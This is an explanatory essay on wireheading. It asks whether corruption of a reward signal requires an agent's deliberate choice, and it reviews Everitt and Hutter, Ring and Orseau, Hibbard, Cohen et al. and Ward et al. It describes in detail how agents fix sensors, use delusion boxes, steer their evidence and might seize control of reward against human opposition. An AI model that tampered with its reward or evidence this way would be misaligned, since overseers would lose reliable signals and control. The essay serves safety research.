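# Deliberate and accidental wireheading: does self-delusion require the agent's own action?

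## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains artificial agents by reward. After the agent acts, an evaluator, either a person or a computer program, sends it a number, high for good results and low for bad ones, and the agent learns to act so that the numbers are high. The designer does not have to spell out how to do the task, so the method suits tasks that are easier to judge than to describe. Its weak point is that the number can change on the way from the evaluator to the agent. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent gets its reward by corrupting the reward signal instead of achieving what the signal should measure. An agent that learns its goals from such a signal is only as safe as the signal, so it matters how the signal gets corrupted, and in particular whether the agent has to corrupt it itself.

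### The reward sent and the reward received

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent is only moderately intelligent, these rewards are enough to make it try to win, since playing well is the only way it can find to get a 1. A much more intelligent agent could modify its reward sensor to always read 1, and its reward would then be the same whether it won, lost or didn't play.

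To describe this properly, we need to distinguish two rewards. The inner reward is what the evaluator gives, before anything can alter it. For example, a chess judge looks at the board and awards 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the observed reward, which has come through a sensor, a cable and perhaps some software, and may have changed on the way. In practice, people who train such agents don't distinguish the two because, as Everitt and Hutter remark, they assume that the reward they send is the reward that arrives.

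The delusion function links the two. Write ř for the inner reward, r for the observed reward and d for the delusion function. Then, in any given state of the world,

r = d(ř).

The simplest d is the identity, d(ř) = ř, which leaves the reward unchanged, so a state with this function is free of delusion. A constant delusion returns the same value for every input. The tampered chess sensor, for example, has d(ř) = 1 for every ř, so a loss, which the judge scores as −1, arrives as 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learners, implements a constant delusion. Its agent moves about a grid, where one tile lets it modify its own sensors so that they replace every reward with the largest number the program can safely handle, roughly 10<sup>16</sup>, which is far more than the agent could earn there without tampering.

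A delusion function can also lower the reward. In a toy experiment, Everitt and Hutter used rewards from −3 to 3 and offered their agents four functions: the identity, a constant 3, a constant −3, and one that flips the sign of every reward. No agent that seeks reward would pick the constant −3 for its own sake, but a broken wire might produce either constant.

In the model, the agent first takes an action, such as moving its arm. The action leads to a new state of the world, which includes the condition of the agent's sensors as well as the position on the board. The judge then values that state using a utility function, which assigns a number to every state, and the delusion function turns the judge's number into the reward that the agent observes. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the observed reward. Everitt and Hutter instead propose a value learner, which does not know the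 judge's utility function, treats each observed reward as evidence about it, and tries to maximise the utility function itself.

The delusion function is part of the state, and its definition doesn't refer to how the world got into that state. A sensor that always reads 1 has the same constant delusion whether the agent rewired it, the agent knocked it against the table, or moisture got in overnight. The definition therefore includes delusions the agent did not cause, which is easy to miss because the literature calls the altered condition self-delusion.

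### Rats, fiction and the delusion box

The wire in wireheading was originally a real one. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, and Peter Milner, a graduate student there, put electrodes into the brains of rats and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (1954). By Olds's own account, reprinted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, the discovery began when one electrode missed its target in the midbrain and ended up in a different nerve pathway. The experimenter gave that rat a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of its box, and the rat kept going back. When the researchers later let an animal stimulate its own brain by pressing a lever, it did so about once every five seconds. A rat that had not eaten for a day stopped where the current came on and never went on to the mash a little further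 along. According to Hibbard (2014), *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, rats in later experiments chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation.

The word "wireheading" is usually credited to Larry Niven, whose science-fiction novella "The Organleggers" appeared in *Galaxy* in January 1969. In it, a detective's old friend has starved to death in his armchair, with an implant in his skull that feeds current to the pleasure centres of his brain. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), people in Niven's world hold that those addicted to the current have only themselves to blame, because everyone who gets the implant knows what it leads to. The detective doubts that his friend was to blame and suspects that somebody else connected him to the current.

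Neither story is a clear case of self-deception. Experimenters put in the rats' electrodes, and a rat pressed the lever because pressing had been rewarding before, which does not require it to know anything about reward centres. The dead man may have had no choice. AI researchers only later used "wireheading" to mean that an agent works out how its reward reaches it and then subverts the mechanism.

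In AI theory, the counterpart of the implant is the delusion box. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced it in 2011, and their paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines it as any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. They divide the world into an inner environment and the box, and every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary move sent to the inner environment and a small program that the box runs on the next observation. This program starts as the identity function, so the box changes nothing until the agent reprograms it. Ring and Orseau argue that most of the kinds of agent they consider would do so.

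In this model, faults and outsiders cannot cause delusions. The box runs only the agent's program, so every delusion results from something the agent did, though the agent may not have intended it. Ring and Orseau add in a note that a learning agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, and they assume that it has explored enough to find out. An agent that is still exploring could presumably set the box to something other than the identity without knowing it. Everitt and Hutter make the delusion function a property of the state, so their model also allows a state with a stuck sensor to follow an action that had nothing to do with sensors.

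Wireheading overlaps with two other terms, reward function tampering and reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "reward function tampering" for an agent's interference with the program that computes its reward, or with that program's output, and gives wireheading as another name for it. Reward hacking is broader and means scoring well on a measure while failing the task the measure stands for. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. In other cases of reward hacking, the measure works as designed but captures the purpose badly.

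Usage varies at the border between wireheading and other reward hacking. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cite an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. They class this as corrupt reward because the points did not match what the designers wanted. On the narrower usage, it is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the score counter worked correctly.

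### Acting, and acting for that effect

The disputed claim comes from the discussion at the end of Everitt and Hutter's paper, after they have argued that their value learner has no incentive to corrupt its reward. They grant that the agent could still corrupt it inadvertently, or that someone else could. But they say that in most realistic scenarios self-delusion "requires deliberate action from the agent's side", and that an accidental case is unlikely. Deliberate tampering should usually take time the agent could have spent on something more useful, so an agent without an incentive probably won't do it. They also use the same idea as a formal assumption in their argument that the agent learns the right utility function.

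That short phrase joins two questions. Must the agent act at all for the signal to go wrong? And if it acts, must it choose the action because of what the action will do to the signal? Somebody who weighs herself every morning to check on a diet can get a false reading in ways that call for different answers:

| How the signal goes wrong | Does the agent's action cause it? | Does the agent choose the action for that effect? | Everyday example |
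|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | Yes | Yes | The dieter turns the dial of the bathroom scale back by two kilos. |
| Unsought side effect of the agent's action | Yes | No | She steadies herself on the washbasin, does not notice that it bears some of her weight, and reads too low a figure. |
| Fault without any action of the agent | No | No | The display freezes and shows the same weight every morning. |
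| Interference by someone else | No | No | Her brother resets the scale as a joke. |

Only turning back the dial is deliberate delusion, meaning corruption caused by an action that the agent chose for its expected effect on the signal. The washbasin and the frozen display are accidental delusion, because nobody sought the false reading. The brother's joke is neither, because someone other than the person on the scale sought the false reading. Such a case is easy to overlook if we divide all corruption into what the agent does on purpose and what happens by accident. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch makes a better division when discussing a related problem, the memory that stores an agent's utility function. She writes that its content might change by accident, because programmers choose to correct a mistake, or in an attempt to wirehead.

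The washbasin case shows that "deliberate action" is ambiguous. In a robot version from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, a house robot steps into the shower and the water short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward. The first time this happens, the robot has chosen to step into the shower but not to corrupt its reward. The shower fits Everitt and Hutter's claim if deliberate action means only that the agent did something on purpose and corruption followed. It is a counterexample if the agent must have acted for the sake of the corruption. The argument about incentives depends on this stricter meaning, since removing an incentive prevents only the actions that it would have motivated. The robot would still have its other reasons for stepping into the shower.

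Doing nothing can be a choice too. Suppose the dieter watches her brother reset the scale and keeps quiet because she likes the new figure. In the formal models, an agent picks from a list of possible actions, and Everitt and Hutter mention that the list could include a "null" action, in which the agent does nothing. An agent that picks this action in order to let a corruption go ahead belongs with the deliberate cases, because it chose the action for its effect on the signal.

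One counterexample does not refute the claim under either reading, because Everitt and Hutter say "most" and "unlikely". They claim that the accidents are rare among realistic agents and realistic sensors. Their paper gives a reason to expect that agents with no incentive to tamper with their sensors will leave them alone. It gives no figures on how often sensors fail by themselves, ordinary actions disturb them or other people interfere with them. Those rates will differ a good deal between a chess program in a sealed simulation and a robot in a bathroom.

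### What depends on the answer

If corruption nearly always takes a deliberate choice, a designer can deal with it by building an agent that has nothing to gain from it. Without that incentive, the observed reward would stay equal to the inner reward, because nothing else is likely to disturb it. This approach is attractive because the designer doesn't have to list in advance the sequences of limb movements that might end in a subverted sensor, a task that Everitt and Hutter call very hard to get right. The designer also doesn't have to inspect the agent's internal representation of the world to see whether it believes its sensors are sound.

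That last step fails if side effects, faults and outsiders are common, and the failure can cause a problem specific to value learners. Suppose the chess agent has no wish to cheat, but its sensor sticks at 1. It loses a game, the judge gives −1, and the agent observes 1. If it takes observed rewards at face value, this is evidence that the judge likes to see it lose. If it then tried to lose as many games as it could, it would be sincerely pursuing a goal it had learned from a broken sensor.

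The signal itself would then need protection from agents that have no desire to corrupt it as much as from those that do. The amount of protection depends on which of the cases is common. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends designs in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. A sensor out of the agent's reach would be safe from both a scheming chess player and a clumsy one. It could still fail by itself, so the designer would want something like a second sensor to compare with the first. Protecting the signal from outsiders is harder, because some of them have good reason to interfere. Heinisch's programmers need access to the signal to correct a mistake, and a saboteur would want the same access. Sealing the signal against everyone would also shut out the people who could repair it.

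## How an agent comes to delude itself on purpose

An agent can come to delude itself through ordinary planning if what it tries to maximise depends on its observations and it knows how to alter them.

### Planning for observed reward

Before it acts, a planning agent goes through the actions open to it. For each one it estimates how likely the action is to lead to each possible state of the world, and how likely it is to observe each reward in that state. It then averages the rewards, weighted by these probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. Everitt and Hutter write this average, the expected observed reward of an action a, as

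V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r.

The sum runs over all states s and all rewards r. B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to s, and B(r | s) is its probability of observing r in s. The inner reward does not appear in the formula, so if the judge gives a state −1 but a doctored sensor reports 1, the state counts as a 1.

Suppose the chess agent expects to beat its current opponent 60 per cent of the time, with no draws. Playing is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Suppose it can also try to fix its sensor at 1, which it expects to work 95 per cent of the time, and that if the attempt fails it will forfeit the game and observe −1. Tampering is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so the agent tampers. With these payoffs, it will do so whenever it thinks tampering is more likely to succeed than playing is to win. If it is sure the tampering will work, honest play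 can at best be worth the same, and only if the agent is certain to win, because 1 is the highest possible reward.

An agent can delude itself on purpose only if it foresees the delusion. If its model of the world didn't predict that opening the sensor would change the reading, the agent would expect to gain nothing by opening it. In Everitt and Hutter's toy experiment, the agent knew the result of every option. It could go straight to any of 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four delusion functions. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported a constant 3.

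The agent in the *AIXIjs* gridworld plans six steps ahead. At first it searches for the tile that dispenses ordinary reward. Once the tile that modifies its sensors comes within six steps, it stops searching and heads straight for that tile. Every action then brings the maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Its objective stayed the same throughout, and only how far ahead it planned determined when it would tamper. The demonstration does not show how often such opportunities arise, because the programmer put the tile there.

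### Four agents with a delusion box

An agent might seek things other than reward, so Ring and Orseau considered four agents that plan in the same way but value different things, and asked which would use a delusion box. They give arguments for their answers but don't claim rigorous proofs.

The reward-maximising agent can program the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. The only thing that might hold it back is doubt about whether the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it would expect in a world with a box if it left the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if we generously assume that a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

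P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that gets an average reward of 0.5 without deluding itself must be more than two-thirds sure that the box works before it will use it, and one that gets 0.9 must be about 91 per cent sure. A higher reward without the box therefore delays the delusion, but an agent that keeps exploring can still become sure enough.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Its designers have to define the goal in terms of observations because the agent has no other information, and it can program the box to display the observations that meet the definition. Whether it does so depends on how much time this saves. If the agent needs five steps to actually reach the goal and three to fake it, it will fake it once it thinks the box is more than 25 per cent likely to exist.

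The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world, it will make many mistakes before it learns how the world works, but fewer before it learns that the world contains a box. Once it gives more than half of its belief to worlds with a box, it programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, and stops making mistakes.

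Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, so it gains most from observations it did not expect. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it "will not consistently use the delusion box", which allows for occasional use. Their argument concerns an idealised version that already knows its environment when it plans, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They think this agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that its aims are very specialised, whereas people will want agents for many purposes.

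Of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeker and the predictor blind themselves, because they have to overwrite what they observe. The reward-maximiser only has to overwrite its reward and can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau also considered what the reward-maximiser would do if the environment could rewrite its code. In a simplified case, they found that it would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it receives the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. This wireheaded agent would therefore have a reason to defend itself rather than sit idle. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a similar danger, in which reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how its reward is provided.

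### A value learner that steers its evidence

A value learner looks safer, because reward is only evidence to it and not its goal. Everitt and Hutter show that this is not enough. In their example, a chess-playing value learner has two candidates for the judge's utility function. The candidate u<sub>1</sub>, which is the true one, counts a loss as bad, and u<sub>2</sub> counts it as good:

| Utility function | Agent's prior probability | Value of the neutral state | Value of the losing state |
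|---|---|---|---|
| u<sub>1</sub> | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u<sub>2</sub> | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

The agent can bring about either state and can also set its own delusion function. If it leaves its sensor alone, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and the neutral state is worth 0, so it will prefer the neutral state.

Now let it consider losing with the sensor fixed at 1. It foresees that it will be in the losing state and observe a reward of 1. Only u<sub>2</sub> gives a 1 in that state, so by Bayes' rule the agent's probability for u<sub>2</sub> after the observation will be

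(1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1.

If u<sub>2</sub> is the right utility function, a loss is worth 1. The agent therefore values the whole plan at 1 and the neutral state at 0, so it loses the game on purpose. It has arranged its evidence to learn a goal that is easy to satisfy.

The agent in the example knows it has fixed the sensor, so it should not count the 1 as evidence, but it has no way to make this correction because its learning rule treats every reward it receives as the judge's own. Everitt and Hutter also consider an agent that knows how its sensors would alter the judge's reward in every state. Such an agent could maximise the expected inner reward, and they think this would probably solve the problem. But they fear that designers could not specify this knowledge properly in most settings, because it is hard to find the condition of the sensors in the internal states of, say,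 a neural network.

The result does not depend on the numbers in the table. When the value learner observes reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions that give s the value r, so the expected utility of s is r under any mixture of the remaining candidates. An unrestricted value learner therefore ranks its actions as an ordinary reward-maximiser does, and Everitt and Hutter have to constrain its actions to make it behave differently. They expect the same difficulty with agents that infer a goal from a person's actions or advice, since an agent can tamper with this evidence too.

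### Utility defined over the world

Another way to avoid self-delusion is to stop defining the agent's aim in terms of observations. Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then apply its utility function to that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs as he believes them to be, so he would avoid a delusion that gave him a wrong idea of how they were.

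Hibbard's main example is a tiny world with three on/off switches. They follow a regular cycle, except that one of them has a 1 per cent chance of taking the wrong position at each step. The agent sees two of the switches and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It also has a delusion box that can replace its view of the two visible switches with any values it chooses. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave the box alone once it has learned how this world works. Its expected utility is the probability that its guess is right, and it can infer the hidden switch with near certainty while it watches the other two. If it turned on the box, it would miss the next irregularity, and its guesses would get worse.

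The proof depends on the irregularity. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly regular world, an agent with an accurate model could predict the switches forever without observing them, so it would neither lose nor gain by using the box and would be indifferent to it. He also acknowledges that he has shown his point by examples and not for a broad class of agents. A designer who does not know what model the agent will learn has to describe in advance the objects the agent should care about, for instance in words or pictures, and rely on the agent to match those descriptions to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails. An inaccurate model would also mislead the agent, though Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, thinks that such an agent would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as harming itself by mistaking one object for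 another.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which the idea works. The program that computes the reward must be able to read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must at least sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress on its task. A problem arises if the agent's predictive model changes. One model might record 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the old notation would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may want to keep its old model. Designers can avoid this by having the agent plan as if its current model would stay in use.

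An agent that perceives the world accurately could still change the people who judge it. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator and treats it as a separate problem. He proposes that the agent evaluate outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that it would gain nothing by altering those values in the meantime.

Everitt and Hutter accept Hibbard's main argument but find a gap in it. A utility function over states can assign value to the condition of the sensors, which is part of the state. They give the example

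u(s) = d<sub>s</sub>(u′(s)),

where u′ produces the inner reward and d<sub>s</sub> is the delusion function in state s. The value of a state is then whatever the sensor would report in it. An agent with this utility function cares about a fact in the world, and it would still fix its sensor at 1. To exclude such cases, Everitt and Hutter require that utility depend only on the rest of the state. The condition of the sensors then drops out of the agent's expected utility, and with it the incentive to tamper. If the condition of the sensors can change the utility of a state by at most some small amount ε, it can change the expected utility of an action by at most ε as well.

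The requirement is easy to meet when a designer writes a chess program's utility function by hand. A value learner has to choose among many candidate utility functions, which may include the one that values the sensor's report. That candidate agrees with every reward the agent will ever observe, whether or not the sensor is working properly, so the agent can't learn that the candidate is wrong. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the candidate's initial probability may be too low to ever give the agent sufficient reason to tamper.

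### Whether reward follows the signal or the world

Hutter later took the possibility more seriously. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never distinguish a message from what the message refers to. When people give the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it has to work out what that something is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

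In the chess case, the agent has two hypotheses about whether its reward depends on the position on the board or on whatever number enters the sensor. As long as the sensor works, both fit every game equally well. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would look for a test that separates them. It might lose a game on purpose while holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the sensor. If the sensor registers a 1, the agent can reject the board hypothesis and keep the sensor hypothesis, which this test cannot disprove because the number registered is always the number that entered.

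Such a test can raise the agent's expected reward even if the agent thinks the sensor hypothesis improbable. Suppose the agent has a thousand games ahead of it, averages 0.2 per game, and gives the hypothesis one chance in a hundred. If the hypothesis is true, the card will raise its reward from 0.2 to 1 in every later game, a total gain of about 800, so the expected gain is about 8. The agent gives up only about 1.2 to run the test, the difference between an average game and a certain loss. With these numbers, it would leave the sensor alone only if it gave the hypothesis a probability below about 0.15 per cent. A low starting probability is therefore a weak safeguard when the agent has a long future, though Everitt and Hutter hoped it would be protection enough.

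Cohen and colleagues state that the conclusion holds only under a few assumptions. The agent has to think of the sensor hypothesis and must not begin with an overwhelming bias against it. It must also lose little by testing the hypothesis and have the means to do so. A program whose only outputs are legal chess moves cannot hold up a card. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary of the paper, also notes that the argument does not apply to simple systems with restricted actions. It reports a further assumption, that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one if winning is possible. People would presumably try to stop an agent from taking over its reward, and the summary compares their chances with those of somebody playing Go against AlphaGo. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently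 advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about winning, because without it, operators might still be able to switch off an agent that satisfied all the others.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways of avoiding the problem, and have concerns about all of them. One is myopia, where the agent cares only about the near future. An agent that cared only about the current game could not use the next thousand games to make up for what it lost by testing. But it would still tamper if it already knew how and could do so quickly, as the agent in *AIXIjs* does with a horizon of six steps. Other proposals weaken the search for the best plan. An agent can imitate people, avoid risk, or choose at random from a set of fairly good actions, which researchers call quantilization, but each of these gives up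 some of the performance that makes an advanced agent useful. If the agent instead infers its goal from human behaviour, which they also discuss, it can steer the evidence as described above.

Another reply is that the agent doesn't care about reward at all. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises the question of whether trained systems really optimise reward. If they don't, Cohen and colleagues' argument describes an idealised planner and may not apply to them.

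### Tests for a deliberate choice

In the examples so far, we know what the agent wants and believes because someone wrote it down. With other agents, we may see only that a corrupted signal followed an action, and we have to infer what the action was for.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes deliberate self-delusion with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions, through the things they affect, to its reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Tampering can therefore be such a goal only if the corrupted signal lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent gets reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain tile,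 as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The path runs from the step to the state of the lens, then to the observation and the reward. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

If there is no such path, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper, however capable it is. If there is one, the agent may or may not have that goal, since an arrow in the diagram means only that one thing can affect another. For example, the house robot whose reward sensor accidentally short-circuits in the shower has the same path, from the shower through the sensor to the reward, as a robot that steps into the shower in order to short-circuit its sensor.

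We can tell these two robots apart by asking whether each would still have stepped into the shower if its sensor had been waterproof. Only the robot that went in to clean the tiles would have. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with a similar question, but changes what an alternative action would cause instead of what the chosen action causes. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure of getting the money anyway, he would leave the garage standing, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

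The chess agent that fixes its sensor is like Bob with the insurance money. If it were guaranteed a reading of 1 whatever it did, it could just as well play chess. The robot in the shower is a subtler case. If it maximises observed reward, a sensor stuck at the maximum is just what it wants, but on its first visit it doesn't know that the water will do this. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy that fits this case closely. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Intention depends on what the agent believes its action will do, so wanting the result and causing it are not enough.

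The waterproof-sensor question gives the wrong answer when an agent has more than one reason to act. Suppose a robot wants both clean tiles and a stuck sensor, and either would be enough to send it into the shower. It would have gone in even with a waterproof sensor, so the question wrongly implies that it did not intend the sensor to get stuck. Ward and colleagues refine their definition to cover several outcomes together. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative action just as good if that action produced all of them. For this robot, the set contains both the clean tiles and the stuck sensor, so it intends both. A further refinement restricts intention to the circumstances in which the action makes a difference. If moisture would have jammed the chess agent's sensor at 1 one night anyway, the agent did not intentionally cause the delusion that night, even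 though it tampered with the sensor.

Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram must contain the same paths for an outcome to be intended as for it to be an instrumental goal. They also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, which an observer can apply without access to the agent's beliefs. In a simulation, for example, an observer could guarantee the maximum reward on every tile and see whether the agent still went to the tile that modifies its sensors. The two versions agree only if the agent chooses optimally under all such changes and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. A clumsy or partly trained agent may not meet these conditions.

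By this test, an agent that holds a card in front of its sensor to see what happens also acts deliberately, though it has no settled preference for false readings yet. It wants information that it can get only by altering the signal. Foreseen side effects do not count as deliberate. Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out indirect intent, the legal term for cases where a person is almost certain to cause a consequence without wanting it. Suppose a value learner steps into the shower to clean the tiles, knowing that the water will ruin its sensor. It would still go in if it were sure to lose the sensor anyway, so the corruption is not deliberate.

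## The assumption that self-delusion must be deliberate

A value learner should learn from the inner reward, but it receives only the observed reward, which can mislead it if the learner's sensor is stuck. Everitt and Hutter nevertheless let their agent treat the observed reward as the inner reward. They justify this with a theorem about the agent's incentives and an assumption about how delusions arise.

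### Comparing two sets of beliefs

The agent in their model has two probability distributions, B and C. B contains the predictions about states and observed rewards that any planning agent needs. C contains the agent's beliefs about the judge, with C(u) being the probability that u is the judge's utility function. The probability C(r | s) that the judge would give reward r in state s is the sum of C(u) over all utility functions u that give s the value r.

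Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree wherever the sensor works, so that B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward in every state without delusion. They need not agree elsewhere. Take the chess agent that steers its evidence by losing with its sensor fixed at 1. In the losing state, its two sets of beliefs are as follows:

| Reward | Probability that the judge gives it (C) | Probability of observing it with an intact sensor (B) | Probability of observing it with the sensor fixed at 1 (B) |
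|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The mismatch in the last column gives the tampering away. Everitt and Hutter therefore call an action a consistency-preserving if

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s with B(s | a) > 0,

that is, in every state the agent thinks the action could lead to. Their value learner may take only such actions, and they assume that it always has at least one. They would have liked to require that the action leave the sensors alone, but designers often can't check this. Checking the rule only takes a comparison of probabilities, which a designer can ask the agent for.

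### The theorem

The value learner rates an action by the utility it expects, judged by the beliefs it will have after it has seen the reward:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s).

The sum runs over all states, rewards and candidate utility functions. C(u | s, r) is the agent's probability for u after it observes r in s. By Bayes' rule, this equals C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives s the value r and 0 otherwise.

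To prove the theorem, we take the average of this later probability over the rewards the agent might observe in s:

Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).

If the action is consistency-preserving, B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel. That leaves C(u) times the sum of C(r | s, u) over all rewards, and this sum is 1 because u gives s exactly one value. The average later probability of u is therefore C(u), the probability it has now. If we put this back into the formula for the value of an action, we get

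V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The value of an action no longer depends on the observed reward, so the agent can't make an action more valuable by changing what its sensor will report. Losing is again worth less to the chess agent than the neutral state, so it no longer loses on purpose.

The agent can still learn. If it loses with an intact sensor, it will observe either −1 or 1, and either way it will know for certain which utility function is the judge's. Its beliefs in the two cases only have to average to its present belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look should not change a person's belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Self-delusion would be like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

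The idea comes from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which considers agents whose decisions affect the values they will come to have. Such an agent, if meant to learn its values by asking a question, may have a motive not to ask, or to ask in a way that gets a different answer. Starting the agent without any values doesn't help, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learning.

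Everitt and Hutter's value learner doesn't simply maximise the shorter formula. An agent that did would never learn anything if C stayed the same throughout. If C changed after every reward, the agent would have a different goal at each step, and it would have reason to stop its own learning so that its later selves kept its present goal. The value learner avoids this conflict because it rates actions by its future beliefs, and the restriction on its actions keeps it from steering those beliefs.

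The theorem removes the incentive to steer the evidence, but it does not remove the incentive created by candidate utility functions that value the sensor's report itself.

### From no incentive to no delusion

Whether the agent learns the right utility function is a separate question, which depends on whether the rewards it observes are the ones the judge gave. Everitt and Hutter assume that the resulting state is free of delusion, and the observed reward equals the inner reward, unless the agent deliberately chooses an action that deludes it, such as modifying its own sensors (Assumption 15, "Deliberate delusion"). By the theorem, the agent has no reason to choose such an action, so they conclude that the two rewards will stay equal and that the agent may learn from the one it observes.

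Everitt and Hutter use a theorem about an agent that treats the observed reward as the inner reward to show that an agent may do so. This looks circular, but the proof does not assume that the two rewards are equal. It uses only the agent's beliefs and how the agent updates them, so it holds even if the agent's sensor is broken. The argument is therefore conditional. If every delusion requires a deliberate choice, an agent that trusts its rewards will have no motive to make them untrustworthy. The argument also requires that the agent not tamper out of indifference, which Everitt and Hutter support by pointing to the time tampering would take.

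The rule itself prevents some of the accidental self-delusion that the assumption excludes, because it forbids any action that the agent thinks could lead to a mismatch, whatever the agent's reason for taking it. Suppose the house robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the shower will jam its sensor at the maximum. The rule then forbids it to step into the shower, even to clean the tiles. A mere lack of incentive to delude itself would not prevent the robot from causing such a foreseen side effect.

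But the rule is too strict for a realistic agent, which would give some small probability to its sensor failing by itself, whatever the agent does. Then no action would satisfy the rule, not even doing nothing. To leave it any choice, the designers would have to make the agent certain that such failures never happen. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the rule could hold on average instead of in every possible state, and whether approximate agreement between B and C would be enough.

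They call the assumption very natural, and support it by noting that practitioners take it for granted that rewards arrive unaltered. This is weak evidence. Many practitioners work with simulations, where the reward passes from one part of a program to another and there is no physical sensor to malfunction. Even when rewards are altered, practitioners can ignore occasional errors without much harm, because most reinforcement learning methods tolerate noise in the reward as long as the errors average out.

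The value learner is far less tolerant of wrong rewards. It rejects every candidate utility function that disagrees with an observed reward, so a single wrong reward can reduce the probability of the judge's true utility function to zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, however many correct rewards follow. If one reward in a thousand is wrong, the chance that at least one of the first thousand is wrong is about 63 per cent. A designer could let the agent allow for errors, but would then have to specify how its sensors fail, which Everitt and Hutter hoped to avoid. Everitt studied faulty rewards with other colleagues a year later.

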